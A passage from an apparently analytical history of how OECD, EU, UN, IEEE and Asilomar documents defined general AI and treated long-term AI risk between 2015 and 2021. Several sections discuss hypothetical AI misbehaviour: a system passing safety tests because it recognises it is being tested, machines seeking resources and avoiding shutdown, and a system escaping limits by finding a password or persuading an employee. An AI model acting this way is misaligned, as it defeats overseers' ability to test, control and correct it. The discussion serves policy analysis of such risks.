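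Their own examples show the difficulty. A child needs to see five to ten pictures of an elephant to recognise one, they wrote, while a deep neural network needs over a million. On that comparison, machines in 2017 were far behind people. But once a machine has learned a pattern, it can apply it at enormous scale, and engineers can easily copy what it has learned. They also noted that machines were already outperforming people at some image recognition in radiology. A machine far from AGI could therefore change a hospital's plans for training radiologists, because that decision depends much more on how well the machine reads images than on how many examples it needed to learn.

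Both OECD texts omit the warning but keep the comparison that prompted it: the best systems are still narrow, and the human mind is far more versatile. This was true, but a reader could easily conclude from it that serious disruption would not come until machines were as versatile as people. The OECD did not draw that conclusion, and the Outlook has several pages on jobs, including skilled ones. But it did not caution readers against that conclusion alongside the comparison, where they were most likely to draw it.

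A definition that lists abilities depends less on comparison with people than one that requires a machine to match them at every task, but deciding how much of each ability is enough still requires that comparison. The OECD might have thought the warning unnecessary once its definition dropped the every-task requirement.

### Could anyone test for the abilities?

According to Box 1.1, an AGI would have a strong associative memory, exercise judgement and make decisions. It would handle multifaceted problems, form concepts and learn from "reading or experience". It would also perceive itself and its surroundings, be inventive and creative, anticipate events, and react to unexpected events in a complex environment. The OECD did not say how strong each ability must be or whether a system needs all of them, though the wording suggests that it does.

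Associative memory is the ability to recall one thing from another, such as a name from a face. An examiner can test it easily by teaching a system a thousand pairs of faces and names, showing it the faces a week later and counting the names it gets right. An ordinary database would get a perfect score, so the test is weak evidence of general intelligence.

Decision making cannot distinguish AGI from narrow AI, because the OECD's definition of an AI system, in the same chapter, already covers machines that make decisions. Judgement is harder to assess. An examiner can measure it where the right answer eventually becomes known, such as whether a borrower repays a loan or whether a biopsy confirms a tumour. When a court decides which parent a child should live with, there is no such answer to check against, so the examiner would have to compare the machine with experienced judges, who disagree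 among themselves.

A good test of learning by reading would be to invent a board game, give the system the written rules and see how well it plays. Because the game is new, the system cannot have seen it in training. Learning from experience would show up as fewer mistakes after practice. The box does not specify whether the learning has to last, so a system that masters the game but forgets it by the next day might or might not qualify. Another difficulty is that "reading or experience" includes a system that can learn in only one of those ways.

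"Perceive itself" is the most troublesome item because it has at least three meanings. It could mean that a robot can detect where its arm is. It could mean that a program can estimate how reliable its answers are, which an examiner can test by checking whether about 80% of the answers it gave with 80% confidence are right. It could also mean conscious self-awareness, for which there is no accepted test. If the OECD meant self-awareness, a machine that could do every job in the economy would still not be AGI unless it was also aware of itself. Miailhe and Hodes reported a broad consensus that machines were not self-aware, and added that self-awareness "may never be possible".

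Creativity can be tested if the examiner accepts the opinion of judges. A panel could score chair designs or proofs of a theorem for novelty and usefulness without knowing which came from people, but it would still need a pass mark. Most adults have never invented anything patentable, so a standard based on inventors would exclude most of them. Creating concepts also ranges from simple to difficult. The Outlook describes software that groups photographs of faces without anyone specifying how many people they show, which is a kind of concept formation, but much simpler than inventing the idea of a gene.

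Examiners can test whether a system reacts to the unexpected by changing the conditions without notice, for instance by closing a road during a delivery or altering the rules halfway through a game. Each surprise works only once, because developers can train for it after they know about it, so examiners need a steady supply of new ones and have to keep them secret. "React" is also a very weak requirement, since a car that stops in front of every unfamiliar object meets it.

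The remaining parts of the definition are multifaceted problems and anticipation. An examiner can test for the first only after deciding which problems count as multifaceted. Anticipation is simpler to test, and a machine already had it in the 1990s. The same chapter describes how the chess computer Deep Blue looked six or more moves ahead.

AlphaGo Zero, a later version of the Go program, shows that the list lacks a test of breadth. According to the same OECD chapter, the program started with random play, learned entirely from games against itself, and overtook every earlier version within 40 days. It learned from experience, made decisions and anticipated its opponent's moves, and many Go players would have called its play creative, but it could do all this only in Go. A general intelligence has such abilities across many kinds of work. The box covers that only with "general intelligent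 action" and "different cognitive functions", so an examiner would have to decide how many kinds of work to include without any guidance from the list.

### The October 2017 conference and the 2019 book

On 26 and 27 October 2017, two weeks after publishing the Outlook, the OECD held the AI conference in Paris that Carblanc had planned at the forum. The OECD summarized the event in *AI: Intelligent Machines, Smart Policies*. The abstract covers the state of machine learning, the uses of AI in fields from satellite data to music, and the case for national and international policy frameworks. The main concerns it lists are transparency, discrimination by algorithms, privacy, liability and safety. AGI is not among the themes, though speakers may have mentioned it in passing.

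The Trade Union Advisory Committee (TUAC), which represents organised labour at the OECD, did discuss general AI in its briefing on the conference, published on 14 November. TUAC (2017) wrote that "we are still far away from general artificial intelligence", which it defined as applications that perform tasks with "comparable or higher level of cognitive capacities and judgement as humans". This was the committee's own assessment, not a report of what speakers had agreed. The definition is another that compares AI with humans, and it appeared a month after the OECD had published one that listed abilities.

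Unlike the OECD's box, TUAC gave a reason for its view. It wrote that no AI system had "flexible cognition or the capacity to make inferences". The claim about flexibility was fair in 2017. Whether the claim about inference was accurate depends on the meaning of the word, since the OECD uses "model inference" for the ordinary step in which any AI model turns data into a prediction or a decision. TUAC presumably meant reasoning that goes beyond the patterns in the data. It gave no date for general AI but wanted policymakers to track new milestones in AI research, as the White House had a year earlier.

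The unions had practical reasons to concentrate on narrow AI. They worried about lost jobs, biased algorithms and who would share the gains from higher productivity. Even translation software could cause all of these problems. They asked for "just transition" principles, a framework that unions first developed to protect workers affected by climate policy.

*Artificial Intelligence in Society* drew on the conference and on the discussions of an expert group that met from September 2018 to February 2019. In the foreword, the OECD says the book aims for a shared understanding of AI "in the present and near term". The first chapter therefore concentrates on applications in use or foreseeable in the short and medium term, and mentions AGI as an example of what it leaves out. Miailhe and Hodes had also discussed AGI and then set it aside in their essay, as had the OECD in the Outlook.

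This helps explain why the definition is so loose. A definition written to set AGI aside needs only enough detail for readers to recognise what is missing. It would need thresholds and tests if officials had to use it to decide whether a particular machine was AGI in order to apply a law or safety rule.

The definition also has less authority than its place in an OECD book suggests. The secretariat prepared both the Outlook and the book, and the digital economy committee cleared each for release by written procedure. The Outlook carries a notice that its opinions do not necessarily reflect the official views of member countries. The OECD's members adopted their Recommendation on AI in May 2019, a month after the committee cleared the book, but did not adopt Box 1.1 with it.

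## European bodies and the dispute over long-term risks, 2017 to 2019

The OECD cut superintelligence from its account of AGI without explaining why. European Union bodies made similar cuts in the same years, but their drafts and amendments are public, so it is easier to see what they removed and who objected to it.

### The Parliament's resolution on robots

In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution asking the European Commission to propose laws on robots, mainly on who is liable when one causes harm. She gave the reasons for the resolution in the opening recitals of the *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016). In one, she wrote that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades" and that, if people did not prepare, this could threaten their ability to control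 what they had made, and perhaps even to "ensure the survival of the species".

Members of the legal affairs committee disagreed about this recital. Kaja Kallas, later prime minister of Estonia, proposed deleting it, according to *Activities of Kaja Kallas related to 2015/2103(INL)* on Parltrack, a site that collects the Parliament's records. Another amendment listed there would have kept the warning but moved the danger to "some future point". The committee settled on a compromise. In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which the committee finished in January, the recital mentions only a possibility that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity "in the long-term" and no longer refers to control or survival.

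The full European Parliament kept that wording in its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, adopted on 16 February 2017. The vote was 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the Parliament's official summary, also titled *Civil law rules on robotics*.

Delvaux's "few decades" was a reasonable reading of the expert surveys of the time. "In the long-term" is also consistent with those surveys, but it is vague enough to include a date in the 23rd century.

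The edit seems to reflect the members' dislike of speculation in general rather than a rejection of the danger. The committee also removed Delvaux's most hopeful claim, that robotics and AI might bring "virtually unbounded prosperity" in the longer term, and a reference to robots becoming self-aware.

Two of their other changes went the opposite way. Delvaux had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification" of results, whereas the adopted text calls for research into "possible long-term risks and opportunities". The committee also added a demand, absent from Delvaux's general principles, that humans have control over intelligent machines "at all times". The resolution therefore contains more of the measures that someone worried about AGI would want than the draft did, but less of the reason for them. It does not explain how humans would keep control of a machine that had surpassed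 human intellectual capacity.

The Parliament did not define such a machine either. It asked the Commission to define "smart autonomous robots" as non-living machines that had "at least a minor physical support", adapted to their environment, and either sensed it or exchanged data with it. The ability to learn was optional. An advanced robotic lawnmower might meet these criteria, but a program that surpassed human intelligence would meet them only if the server it ran on counted as physical support.

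The resolution was a request, since only the Commission could propose the law. The Parliament asked for legislation on questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", or until 2032 at the latest. Members who took "long-term" to mean after 2032 could vote for the recital without expecting the law to address its subject.

### The Economic and Social Committee's opinion

The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other civil groups, adopted an opinion on AI on its own initiative on 31 May 2017. Catelijne Muller was the rapporteur, the member responsible for drafting it. The full title in the Dutch text, *Kunstmatige intelligentie* (2017), covers the single market, production, consumption, employment and society, so superintelligence was not the opinion's main subject.

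The European Economic and Social Committee named superintelligence, which the Parliament had not. According to City A.M.'s *Artificial Intelligence is a threat to society*, it was one of 11 areas of concern, along with ethics and safety. In a press release, the Committee listed it last, after warfare, and argued that businesses could not deal with these challenges alone. In the same release, Muller called for a European ethical code and European standards for AI "much as we now have for food and household appliances". Much like the Parliament, the Committee also wanted people to remain in command of machines.

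Product standards are better suited to most of the Committee's concerns than to superintelligence. An inspector can certify a toaster because they understand how it works and can try to make it fail. A system far more capable than the inspector might pass a test only because it recognised that it was being tested.

In March 2018 three commissioners announced that they would set up an expert group on AI. Muller told EU Reporter that this fully took up the Committee's requests, including the one for an ethical code. The announcement did come after the Committee's opinion, and the group did produce the Commission's ethics guidelines. But the Parliament had also asked for an ethical framework, three months before the Committee did, so the opinion was at most one cause of the Commission's plans.

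### How the expert group defined general AI

The Commission appointed the High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Its 52 members came from universities, companies and civil society. On 18 December they published a draft of their ethics guidelines and a separate paper defining AI. The definition paper carries a notice that it is the group's opinion and not the Commission's.

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *A definition of AI* (2018) defines a general AI system as one that "can perform most activities that humans can do" and narrow AI systems as those that can perform "one or few specific tasks". It classes every AI system then in use as narrow.

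This definition compares the system with humans, but its threshold differs from that of the 2016 American definition. "Most" is easier to satisfy than the full range of cognitive tasks, but "activities" could include physical ones such as cooking, nursing and climbing a ladder. A program that did all office work might therefore still not qualify because it has no body. The group did not specify how well the system must perform.

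There is also a gap between the two categories. A system that can do 200 different tasks does more than a few, but far short of most of what people do. The group could ignore this gap in 2018 because almost nothing fell into it, but today's chatbots fall into it.

The group named three capabilities that general AI would need and that researchers did not yet know how to build: common sense, self-awareness and the ability to "define its own purpose". It gave these as examples of the obstacles, not as part of the definition. A machine that did most human activities without being self-aware would still be general AI, and the group would have been wrong that self-awareness was necessary.

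Common sense is the most straightforward of the three. The group's running example is a cleaning robot that photographs a floor and decides whether it is dirty. Engineers can train it on thousands of pictures of clean and dirty floors. A robot with common sense would also recognize that a wedding ring under the table is not dirt, even if no training picture had a ring in it.

Self-awareness is as ambiguous in the definition paper as "perceive itself" is in the OECD's list. The paper does not make clear whether general AI would have to be conscious or only monitor its own condition. In a footnote to the draft guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI described five levels of machine autonomy. At the fourth level, engineers could create "some degree of self-awareness" to make a system stable and resilient. Another footnote discusses "self-conscious" systems that might suffer.

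General AI probably does not need to define its own purpose. Many people do skilled and varied work towards goals that an employer sets, and a machine could presumably do the same. The requirement also conflicts with the group's definition of AI, which covers systems that act "given a complex goal". The paper explains that current systems receive that goal from a human. Taken literally, the definition would exclude a machine that defined its own purpose, even though the group makes that ability a condition for general AI.

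The clash matters because a machine that chooses its own purposes is much harder to control. The group treated this ability as a requirement for general AI, which implied that even a very versatile tool would not qualify. That is a substantial claim for a paper the group itself called "a very crude oversimplification of the state of the art".

The group revised its definition of AI in April 2019. The new version describes AI systems as software, "and possibly also hardware", and adds that they can use symbolic rules or learn a numeric model. It no longer requires systems to choose their actions "according to pre-defined parameters", a condition that suited learning systems badly. It keeps the phrase "given a complex goal", so the difficulty over systems that choose their own purposes remained.

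The revised wording spread further than anything the group wrote about general AI. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Samoili, López Cobo and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre used it as the starting point for AI Watch, the Commission's AI monitoring service. They collected 55 documents from 1955 to 2019 that define AI. Of these, 29 are policy or institutional papers, including 12 from the EU or its member countries.

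Definitions in the collection commonly mention four features: perceiving the environment, processing information, making decisions and achieving set goals. General AI is not among them, and it has no heading in the taxonomy of AI based on the collection, although common sense reasoning is listed there as an ordinary branch of research alongside automated reasoning. General AI was evidently marginal to how European officials defined the field, but they may still have discussed it often. The expert group's own paper, for example, discusses it at length without including it in its definition of AI. The collection also leaves out the Parliament's resolution and the Economic and Social Committee's opinion, the two earlier EU texts that had raised the prospect of AI beyond human ability.

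### What the draft guidelines said about the long term

The draft guidelines had a section on critical concerns. The first four were identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass as human, scoring of citizens by governments, and autonomous weapons. The fifth was "potential longer-term concerns". The group opened that subsection by admitting that it had been "highly controversial" and that members had not agreed on it, and asked the public for comments.

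In the subsection, the group argued that all AI at the time worked in one domain and needed human engineers to specify its targets precisely. It considered more worrying developments conceivable over a longer period, although any discussion of them was speculative. Their probability might be very low, but the harm could be very high, so the group recommended keeping them in mind and funding research to reduce the uncertainty. It gave three examples, all of which seemed "to belong to the very distant future": artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and AGI that improves itself repeatedly without supervision.

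A footnote explains the worry about AGI. Suppose engineers carefully give an AGI human values, and it then designs a more powerful successor, which designs another. The engineers worked only on the first system, and nothing guarantees that the values survive each step. If each generation independently had a 99% chance of passing them on intact, the chance that they survived 100 generations would be about 37%.

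The group claimed only that the permanence of the goals "would not be assured". That remains true even if a capable system would check its successors carefully to make sure they kept working towards its goals. Such checks might bring the 99% much closer to 100%, but if the engineers got the values slightly wrong in the first system, the checks would preserve the mistake.

The footnotes on the other two examples have less to do with general intelligence, because neither an artificial consciousness nor an artificial moral agent would have to be good at most human activities. An artificial consciousness might suffer, and people might have to grant it rights. The group noted that laboratories in France, the United States and Japan were already trying to build one. An artificial moral agent would make its own moral judgements and act on them, which would make it hard to keep responsibility with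 humans.

The draft is least convincing on probability. The main text suggests that the probability of the long-term risks may be very low, but a footnote on "black swans", rare events with a large impact, states that science cannot compute it. There is no basis for calling a probability very low if nobody can compute it. The recommendation to do research is still sound, and arguably stronger if the probability is unknown, because the possible harm is so large that it would be very useful to learn whether the risk is one in ten or one in a million.

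### The final guidelines and Metzinger's criticism

The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). The final guidelines, published on 8 April, cut the long-term material heavily and reduced the three scenarios to a footnote. According to Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines*, the footnote records that some members thought strong AI, artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and superintelligence could be examples of long-term risks, while many others considered this unrealistic.

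Calling the scenarios "unrealistic" is an odd reply to the draft, which had already conceded that they might be very unlikely. The open question was whether an unlikely catastrophe deserves some attention. The objection answers that question only if "unrealistic" means impossible, or so improbable that even research would be a waste.

Klöver and Fanta, two journalists who interviewed members of the group, give the fullest account of the dispute. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz who had worked on the long-term section with others, told the journalists that its scenarios were very unlikely but that the group should not ignore them. Other members thought the section went too far. Klöver and Fanta report that two of them, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the long-term concerns stayed in.

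The group also fought over "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out. It had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to draw them up. The two proposed banning, among other things, research on autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens. Klöver and Fanta write that industry representatives pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and it does not appear in the final text. By their count, 26 of the group's 52 members came from companies or their lobby associations, and only four were experts in ethics.

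Before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) called them "strongly industry-dominated" in slides for an event at the European Parliament on 19 March, and said that no non-negotiable red lines were left. After publication, he described them in *Ethics washing made in Europe* as a compromise he was "not proud" of, but still the best in the world on the subject. By "ethics washing" he meant that companies organise ethical debates to delay regulation. Times Higher Education reported that he made the same point in a speech to university leaders.

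In the same article, Metzinger makes his sharpest remark about the long term, that the guidelines' real substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Häggström (2019) quotes it in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had helped Metzinger with text for the guidelines late in the process. None of that text made the final version, and he shared Metzinger's disappointment, so his account is well informed but hardly neutral.

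Metzinger's charge against industry is much better supported for the red lines than for the long-term risks. A ban on facial recognition would cost some companies money, and members of the group identified the lobbyists who opposed the red lines. The two people named as opposing the long-term section were academics. Floridi has disclosed that Google, which was represented in the group, funded some of his research, but that is poor evidence of why he objected. Companies had little to lose from a paragraph about the very distant future, and might have welcomed one that drew attention away from facial recognition.

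There was a reasonable case for cutting long-term risks from the guidelines and covering them in another document, but not for calling them unrealistic. The guidelines were for people already building and using AI, and they end with a checklist for developers. A company with a system for sorting job applications can do nothing about self-improving AGI, and a reader who came across artificial consciousness in such a document might take the rest less seriously.

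Floridi answered the critics in May 2019 in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, though not on this point. He cites Metzinger's article among those describing the guidelines as weak or too general. He replies that ethics is needed alongside law because it can guide new legislation and set higher standards than the law does. He also argues that a common European benchmark is better than the existing "supermarket" of more than 70 sets of principles, from which companies can pick whichever justifies what they already do. These are fair answers to the charge of ethics washing, and legislation did follow, as he expected, with the EU AI Act.

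He argues that "innovate first, fix later" is a mistake with AI, and that society should not settle the big questions about it by trial and error, but he does not mention long-term risks or the threat to withdraw. Metzinger could have used the same argument for keeping the section, since a self-improving AGI that lost its human values might leave nobody able to fix it later. Floridi could reply that this kind of planning is for technologies that exist or are clearly on the way. They would then disagree about how far away AGI was, and the group's only published estimate was "the very distant future".

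## United Nations bodies and expert forums, 2015 to 2021

On 7 October 2015, a year before the White House report and the OECD forum, Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark briefed diplomats on the dangers of AI at the United Nations headquarters in New York. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and had published the book *Superintelligence* in 2014. Tegmark, a physicist, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on extreme risks from technology. UN bodies published several texts on AI over the next six years, but groups outside government said more about AGI and how to respond to it.

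### The briefing in New York

Georgia's diplomatic mission organised the meeting with the UN Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). The main subject was national plans for dealing with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) dangers, and Georgia had been the first country to adopt such a plan with UNICRI's support. UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015) puts the attendance at 130 people from more than 65 countries. The meeting was a side event, which a country's mission can hold alongside the official sessions, so nothing the speakers said committed the UN.

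Accounts of the AI briefing differ in emphasis. UNICRI wrote mainly about misuse, and warned that terrorists might want autonomous machines to deliver nuclear or chemical materials. Tegmark (2015), in *AI safety at the United Nations*, gave the topic more broadly as "how to avoid AI risk". Gizmodo reported a special discussion of artificial superintelligence, "AI whose capabilities greatly exceed those of humans". (It also dated the meeting to 14 October, which is when Tegmark posted his note. The Future of Humanity Institute agrees with UNICRI on the 7th.)

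These dangers require different responses. Police and customs officers can use familiar methods against a drone carrying nerve gas, because it does what a terrorist wants. A superintelligence outside human control could be dangerous even if everyone who built it meant well, in which case police would have no criminal to catch.

UNICRI's later work continued to focus on crime. It already had a new programme on the security implications of AI and robotics at the time of the briefing, so Bostrom and Tegmark can hardly have caused it. The institute later opened a Centre for AI and Robotics in The Hague. In April 2019 it returned to New York for an event with Interpol, Georgia, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates. UNICRI's *High-Level Event* (2019) describes the subject as the use of AI to prevent crime and terrorism, and the challenges that come with it.

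### What UNIDIR told weapons negotiators

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts or bans weapons such as blinding lasers. Before their expert group met in April 2018, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) issued *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2018), a primer on AI for the delegates. The primer carries a notice that UNIDIR alone is responsible for its views.

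The primer has no named authors. Suchman (2018) pointed this out in *Unpriming the pump* and suspected that the views of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, were well represented, because UNIDIR gave special thanks to Paul Scharre, who worked there. The concern is fair for a text on weapons, but it matters less for the passages on AGI, where most references are to AI researchers and writers on superintelligence.

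UNIDIR classed every existing system as narrow AI, with intelligence "limited to a single task or domain of knowledge". It listed seven names for AI without this limitation, including AGI, "transformative AI" and "true AI". It said the names differ slightly in meaning but all refer to "a future form of AI" that overcomes the limitations of task-specific systems. One of the seven is "general-purpose AI", which lawmakers now use for AI that already exists.

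This definition is based on breadth, and UNIDIR was unusually specific about the obstacles to achieving it. One was "catastrophic forgetting". A neural network learns by adjusting the connections between its artificial neurons. If engineers train it on chess and then on Go, the Go training changes connections the network relied on for chess, and it gets worse at chess. The other obstacle was that systems generally could not transfer a skill from one task to a related one. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by a single method, but DeepMind had to train a separate copy for each game. UNIDIR added that the earlier AlphaGo reportedly played badly on a board of a different size, though its source was an answer on Quora.

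An examiner could check for forgetting by teaching a system a second game and then retesting it on the first. But engineers can avoid forgetting by training one network on many tasks at once. Such a network may be broad even if it cannot keep learning afterwards, and it is unclear from UNIDIR's wording whether it would count as general.

UNIDIR was wary of using humans as the standard for general AI. It saw no reason to think that advanced AI would reason like humans or learn the same subjects, and suggested that a general system might be superhuman at some tasks in several fields and worse than people at others. The American definition of 2016 would exclude such a system, however powerful, though weapons negotiators would still have good reason to worry about it.

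UNIDIR said more about timing than the OECD did a year later. It reported that several recent surveys suggested human-level AI would arrive around the 2040s, and that researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years, or by the early 2060s. Some researchers thought it possible within a decade, and others thought it unlikely within a century. UNIDIR advised scepticism about all these dates because nobody knew what more advanced AI would require and scientists understood human intelligence poorly.

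UNIDIR was more confident about superintelligence, which it defined as AI that could vastly exceed human intelligence "in all possible domains". Given the limitations of existing systems, there appeared to be "no danger" of it in the near term. That was a reasonable judgment for the next few years, but a few years is a short horizon for a treaty. The weapons convention was 38 years old when UNIDIR wrote in 2018. A new agreement that lasted as long would still be in force in 2056, after the date when several of the surveys expected human-level AI.

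The negotiators nevertheless had practical reasons to leave AGI aside. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) records that their mandate covered emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons. A weapon can be lethal and autonomous without being general. For example, a missile that recognises only tanks could still choose its own target. A better definition of AGI would also not have addressed UNIDIR's concerns about AI in war, because they apply to narrow systems too. Biased data can cause such systems to behave wrongly, an enemy will try to create situations they are not prepared for, and their accidents can kill people.

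One of UNIDIR's arguments for human responsibility depends on AI being narrow. UNIDIR called the intelligence of current systems "brittle" and concluded that people must know when and where to use them. This argument would be weaker if a machine could recognise situations it could not handle. UNIDIR also argued that people might choose to stay involved for reasons of values or ethics even where the technology no longer required them, and that argument would still apply.

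### Whether a capable machine stays within its limits

UNIDIR distinguished intelligence from autonomy, which it defined as a system's freedom in accomplishing its goals. A chess grandmaster with tied hands may know the best move but be unable to make it. UNIDIR wrote that intelligent systems "do not spontaneously become more autonomous", because humans decide how much freedom to give them.

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, had published a less reassuring view in 2016, in the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Its chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence cites arguments by Bostrom and by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro that sufficiently capable systems are likely to seek resources and preserve themselves unless their objectives explicitly discourage it. For example, a machine built to deliver as many parcels as possible would deliver more if it controlled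 more vans and computers, and none if someone switched it off. It would therefore have an incentive to gain resources and keep running, although nobody gave it either goal.

UNIDIR's and IEEE's views conflict only over machines that can loosen their own restrictions. UNIDIR was right about the chess programs and driverless cars it discussed, but a system that could find a password or persuade an employee to help might gain freedom that nobody had decided to give it. IEEE advised making systems "safe by design", so that they would be safe even without confinement and monitoring, and keeping those measures as a backup. By that standard, confinement alone is a poor safeguard against a system with harmful goals.

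IEEE defined AGI loosely, as a term sometimes used for "future highly capable AI systems". Elsewhere in the chapter, it measured capability by how complex a system's objectives are, how autonomously it pursues them and in how many domains. This scale has no threshold, which suits an argument that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as capability grows. IEEE gave no date for such systems, but said they might transform the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution had.

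IEEE argued for acting early because safety is difficult to add later. It gave the example of the programming language C, whose designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start. That saved memory, but it exposed programs to buffer overflow attacks, in which an intruder sends more text than the program has room for. Decades later these attacks were still among the most common and damaging. IEEE feared that an AI team could similarly adopt a method that produces capable systems nobody understands, and then find it very hard to switch.

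The comparison is imperfect because the designers of C had a known alternative, whereas in 2016 nobody could be sure which methods would lead to AI that was both highly capable and easy to understand. Even so, it is another example of a precaution that is worthwhile only if the long-term fears are justified. A slower method that is easier to control may be well worth using for a program that its makers intend to develop into AGI, though perhaps not for one that sorts photographs. The makers have to choose the method years before they reach AGI.

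IEEE also asked organisations to set up review boards of impartial experts for projects that aimed at very capable AI. The boards would be involved from the start and agree in advance on events that trigger a special review, such as a system that far outperforms expectations, improves itself rapidly or resists correction. These triggers partly make up for the missing threshold, since a board can act on them without deciding whether the system is AGI. But IEEE addressed its recommendations on AGI to research teams and institutions, and did not explain in its chapter what happens if a company ignores its own board.

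The second version, in 2017, kept a chapter on the subject. IEEE said the project had several hundred participants from six continents by then. They worked on everything from personal data to engineering courses, so the number does not show how many shared the chapter's concerns.

### Planning without agreement

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, California, that produced 23 principles. Most concern subjects such as privacy, transparency and shared prosperity, but the last five are about "longer-term issues". *Asilomar AI Principles* (Future of Life Institute, 2017) defines neither AGI nor superintelligence and gives no dates. *How Smart Can AI Get?* (Conn, 2017), an article on the principles, describes a major change coming "over unknown timescales".

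Principle 19 is the most relevant to the dispute over AGI. It states that, since there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". This does not mean that AI has no limits, which would itself be a strong assumption. The principle is compatible with Bryson's point that no machine can examine every option. It is also compatible with a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2200, because it concerns what AI could eventually do, not when.

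The principle can be used to test plans that assume AI will never be able to do something. For example, UNIDIR thought AI was unlikely to replace doctors entirely, because explaining a diagnosis to a patient takes empathy and a grasp of context, which were much harder for machines in 2018. A health ministry that trained doctors for 40-year careers on that basis would be assuming that this difficulty was permanent. The principle would require the ministry only to consider what it would do if AI overcame the difficulty, not to train fewer doctors.

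The European Commission's expert group also had no consensus on long-term AI, but it responded by reducing the subject to a footnote. Participants at Asilomar kept the question open because they lacked consensus. The Asilomar principle is better reasoned on this point, because disagreement among experts is poor evidence that a risk is negligible.

Under Principle 21, planning should be in proportion to the "expected impact" of a risk, which usually means its probability multiplied by the harm. A 10% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people has an expected toll of 100 deaths. A 0.1% chance of a disaster that kills a million has an expected toll of 1,000, so it deserves more attention even though it is a hundred times less likely. This rule is difficult to apply because the principles include no method for estimating the probability.

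Principle 22 would put AI that improves or copies itself rapidly under "strict safety and control measures", but it does not specify the measures or who would enforce them. About 1,200 AI and robotics researchers have signed the principles. They signed all 23 together, so the total does not show how many cared about superintelligence and how many about privacy.

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, published its own assessment of AI in the same month. A chapter of its *Global Risks Report 2017* (2017) covers risks to decision-making, security and governance, including the effects of automation on manual and office jobs. The Forum also asked experts about 12 emerging technologies, and they judged AI and robotics to have the greatest potential benefits and harms and the greatest need for better governance, according to the Forum's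 *Under-Employed, Under-Inclusive and Under Threat* (2017).

The New Economy's *Artificial intelligence could pose an ‘existential threat’* took its headline from superintelligence, the most dramatic possibility. The experts' ranking only weakly supports that emphasis, because it covered AI and robotics as a whole, and someone worried only about unemployment and driverless cars could have given the same answers.

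### Shared sources and later influence

| | IEEE, 2016 | Future of Life Institute, 2017 | UNIDIR, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Future highly capable AI systems" | Superintelligence, undefined | "A future form of AI" without the limitations of narrow AI |
| Timing | None | None | Surveys pointing to the 2040s, or even odds by the early 2060s |
| Main long-term risk | Harmful behaviour that nobody intended | "Catastrophic or existential risks" | Superintelligence, but not in the near term |
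| Action on AGI or superintelligence | Safe design and review boards | Planning in proportion to the risk; strict controls on self-improving AI | None |

Bostrom's work connects all three texts. IEEE quotes a norm from page 254 of his book, that superintelligence should benefit everyone and serve "widely shared ethical ideals". Principle 23 from Asilomar repeats the norm in nearly the same words and adds "rather than one state or organization". UNIDIR recommends the same book for further reading on the dangers and cites Bostrom's survey with Vincent Müller.

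The White House had used that survey too. UNIDIR also cites the AI Impacts project, whose review of surveys Miailhe and Hodes had quoted in the essay behind the OECD's text. The similar dates in American, OECD-related and UN documents therefore came largely from the same few surveys rather than from independent estimates.

There is less evidence that the principles influenced later policy. The clearest case is the California Legislature's resolution *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), which reproduces them, including the one about upper limits. This shows that legislators were still using the text six years later. However, a resolution of this kind does not regulate anyone, and reproducing the principles does not show that anyone changed their plans because of them.

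### UNESCO's Recommendation

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, produced the most authoritative UN text of this period. In 2019, its advisory commission on the ethics of science and technology, COMEST, published a preliminary study that described AI as machines that imitate certain functions of human intelligence, such as perception, learning and problem-solving. "Certain functions" could mean two or nearly all of them, so the description covers both narrow and general AI.

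In November 2019 UNESCO's member states asked for a recommendation on the ethics of artificial intelligence, and experts began drafting it the next year. UNESCO's *Toward a draft text of a recommendation*, a working document for the drafters, opens with a question from John C. Havens, who led the IEEE project: "How will machines know what we value if we don’t know it ourselves?" IEEE's concern with human values had therefore reached UNESCO, but the quotation is not evidence that IEEE's chapter on AGI had.

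UNESCO's member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. They declined to give a single definition of AI, on the grounds that it would have to change as the technology did. The text describes AI systems broadly as those that process data in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour, and it has no separate definition of general AI.

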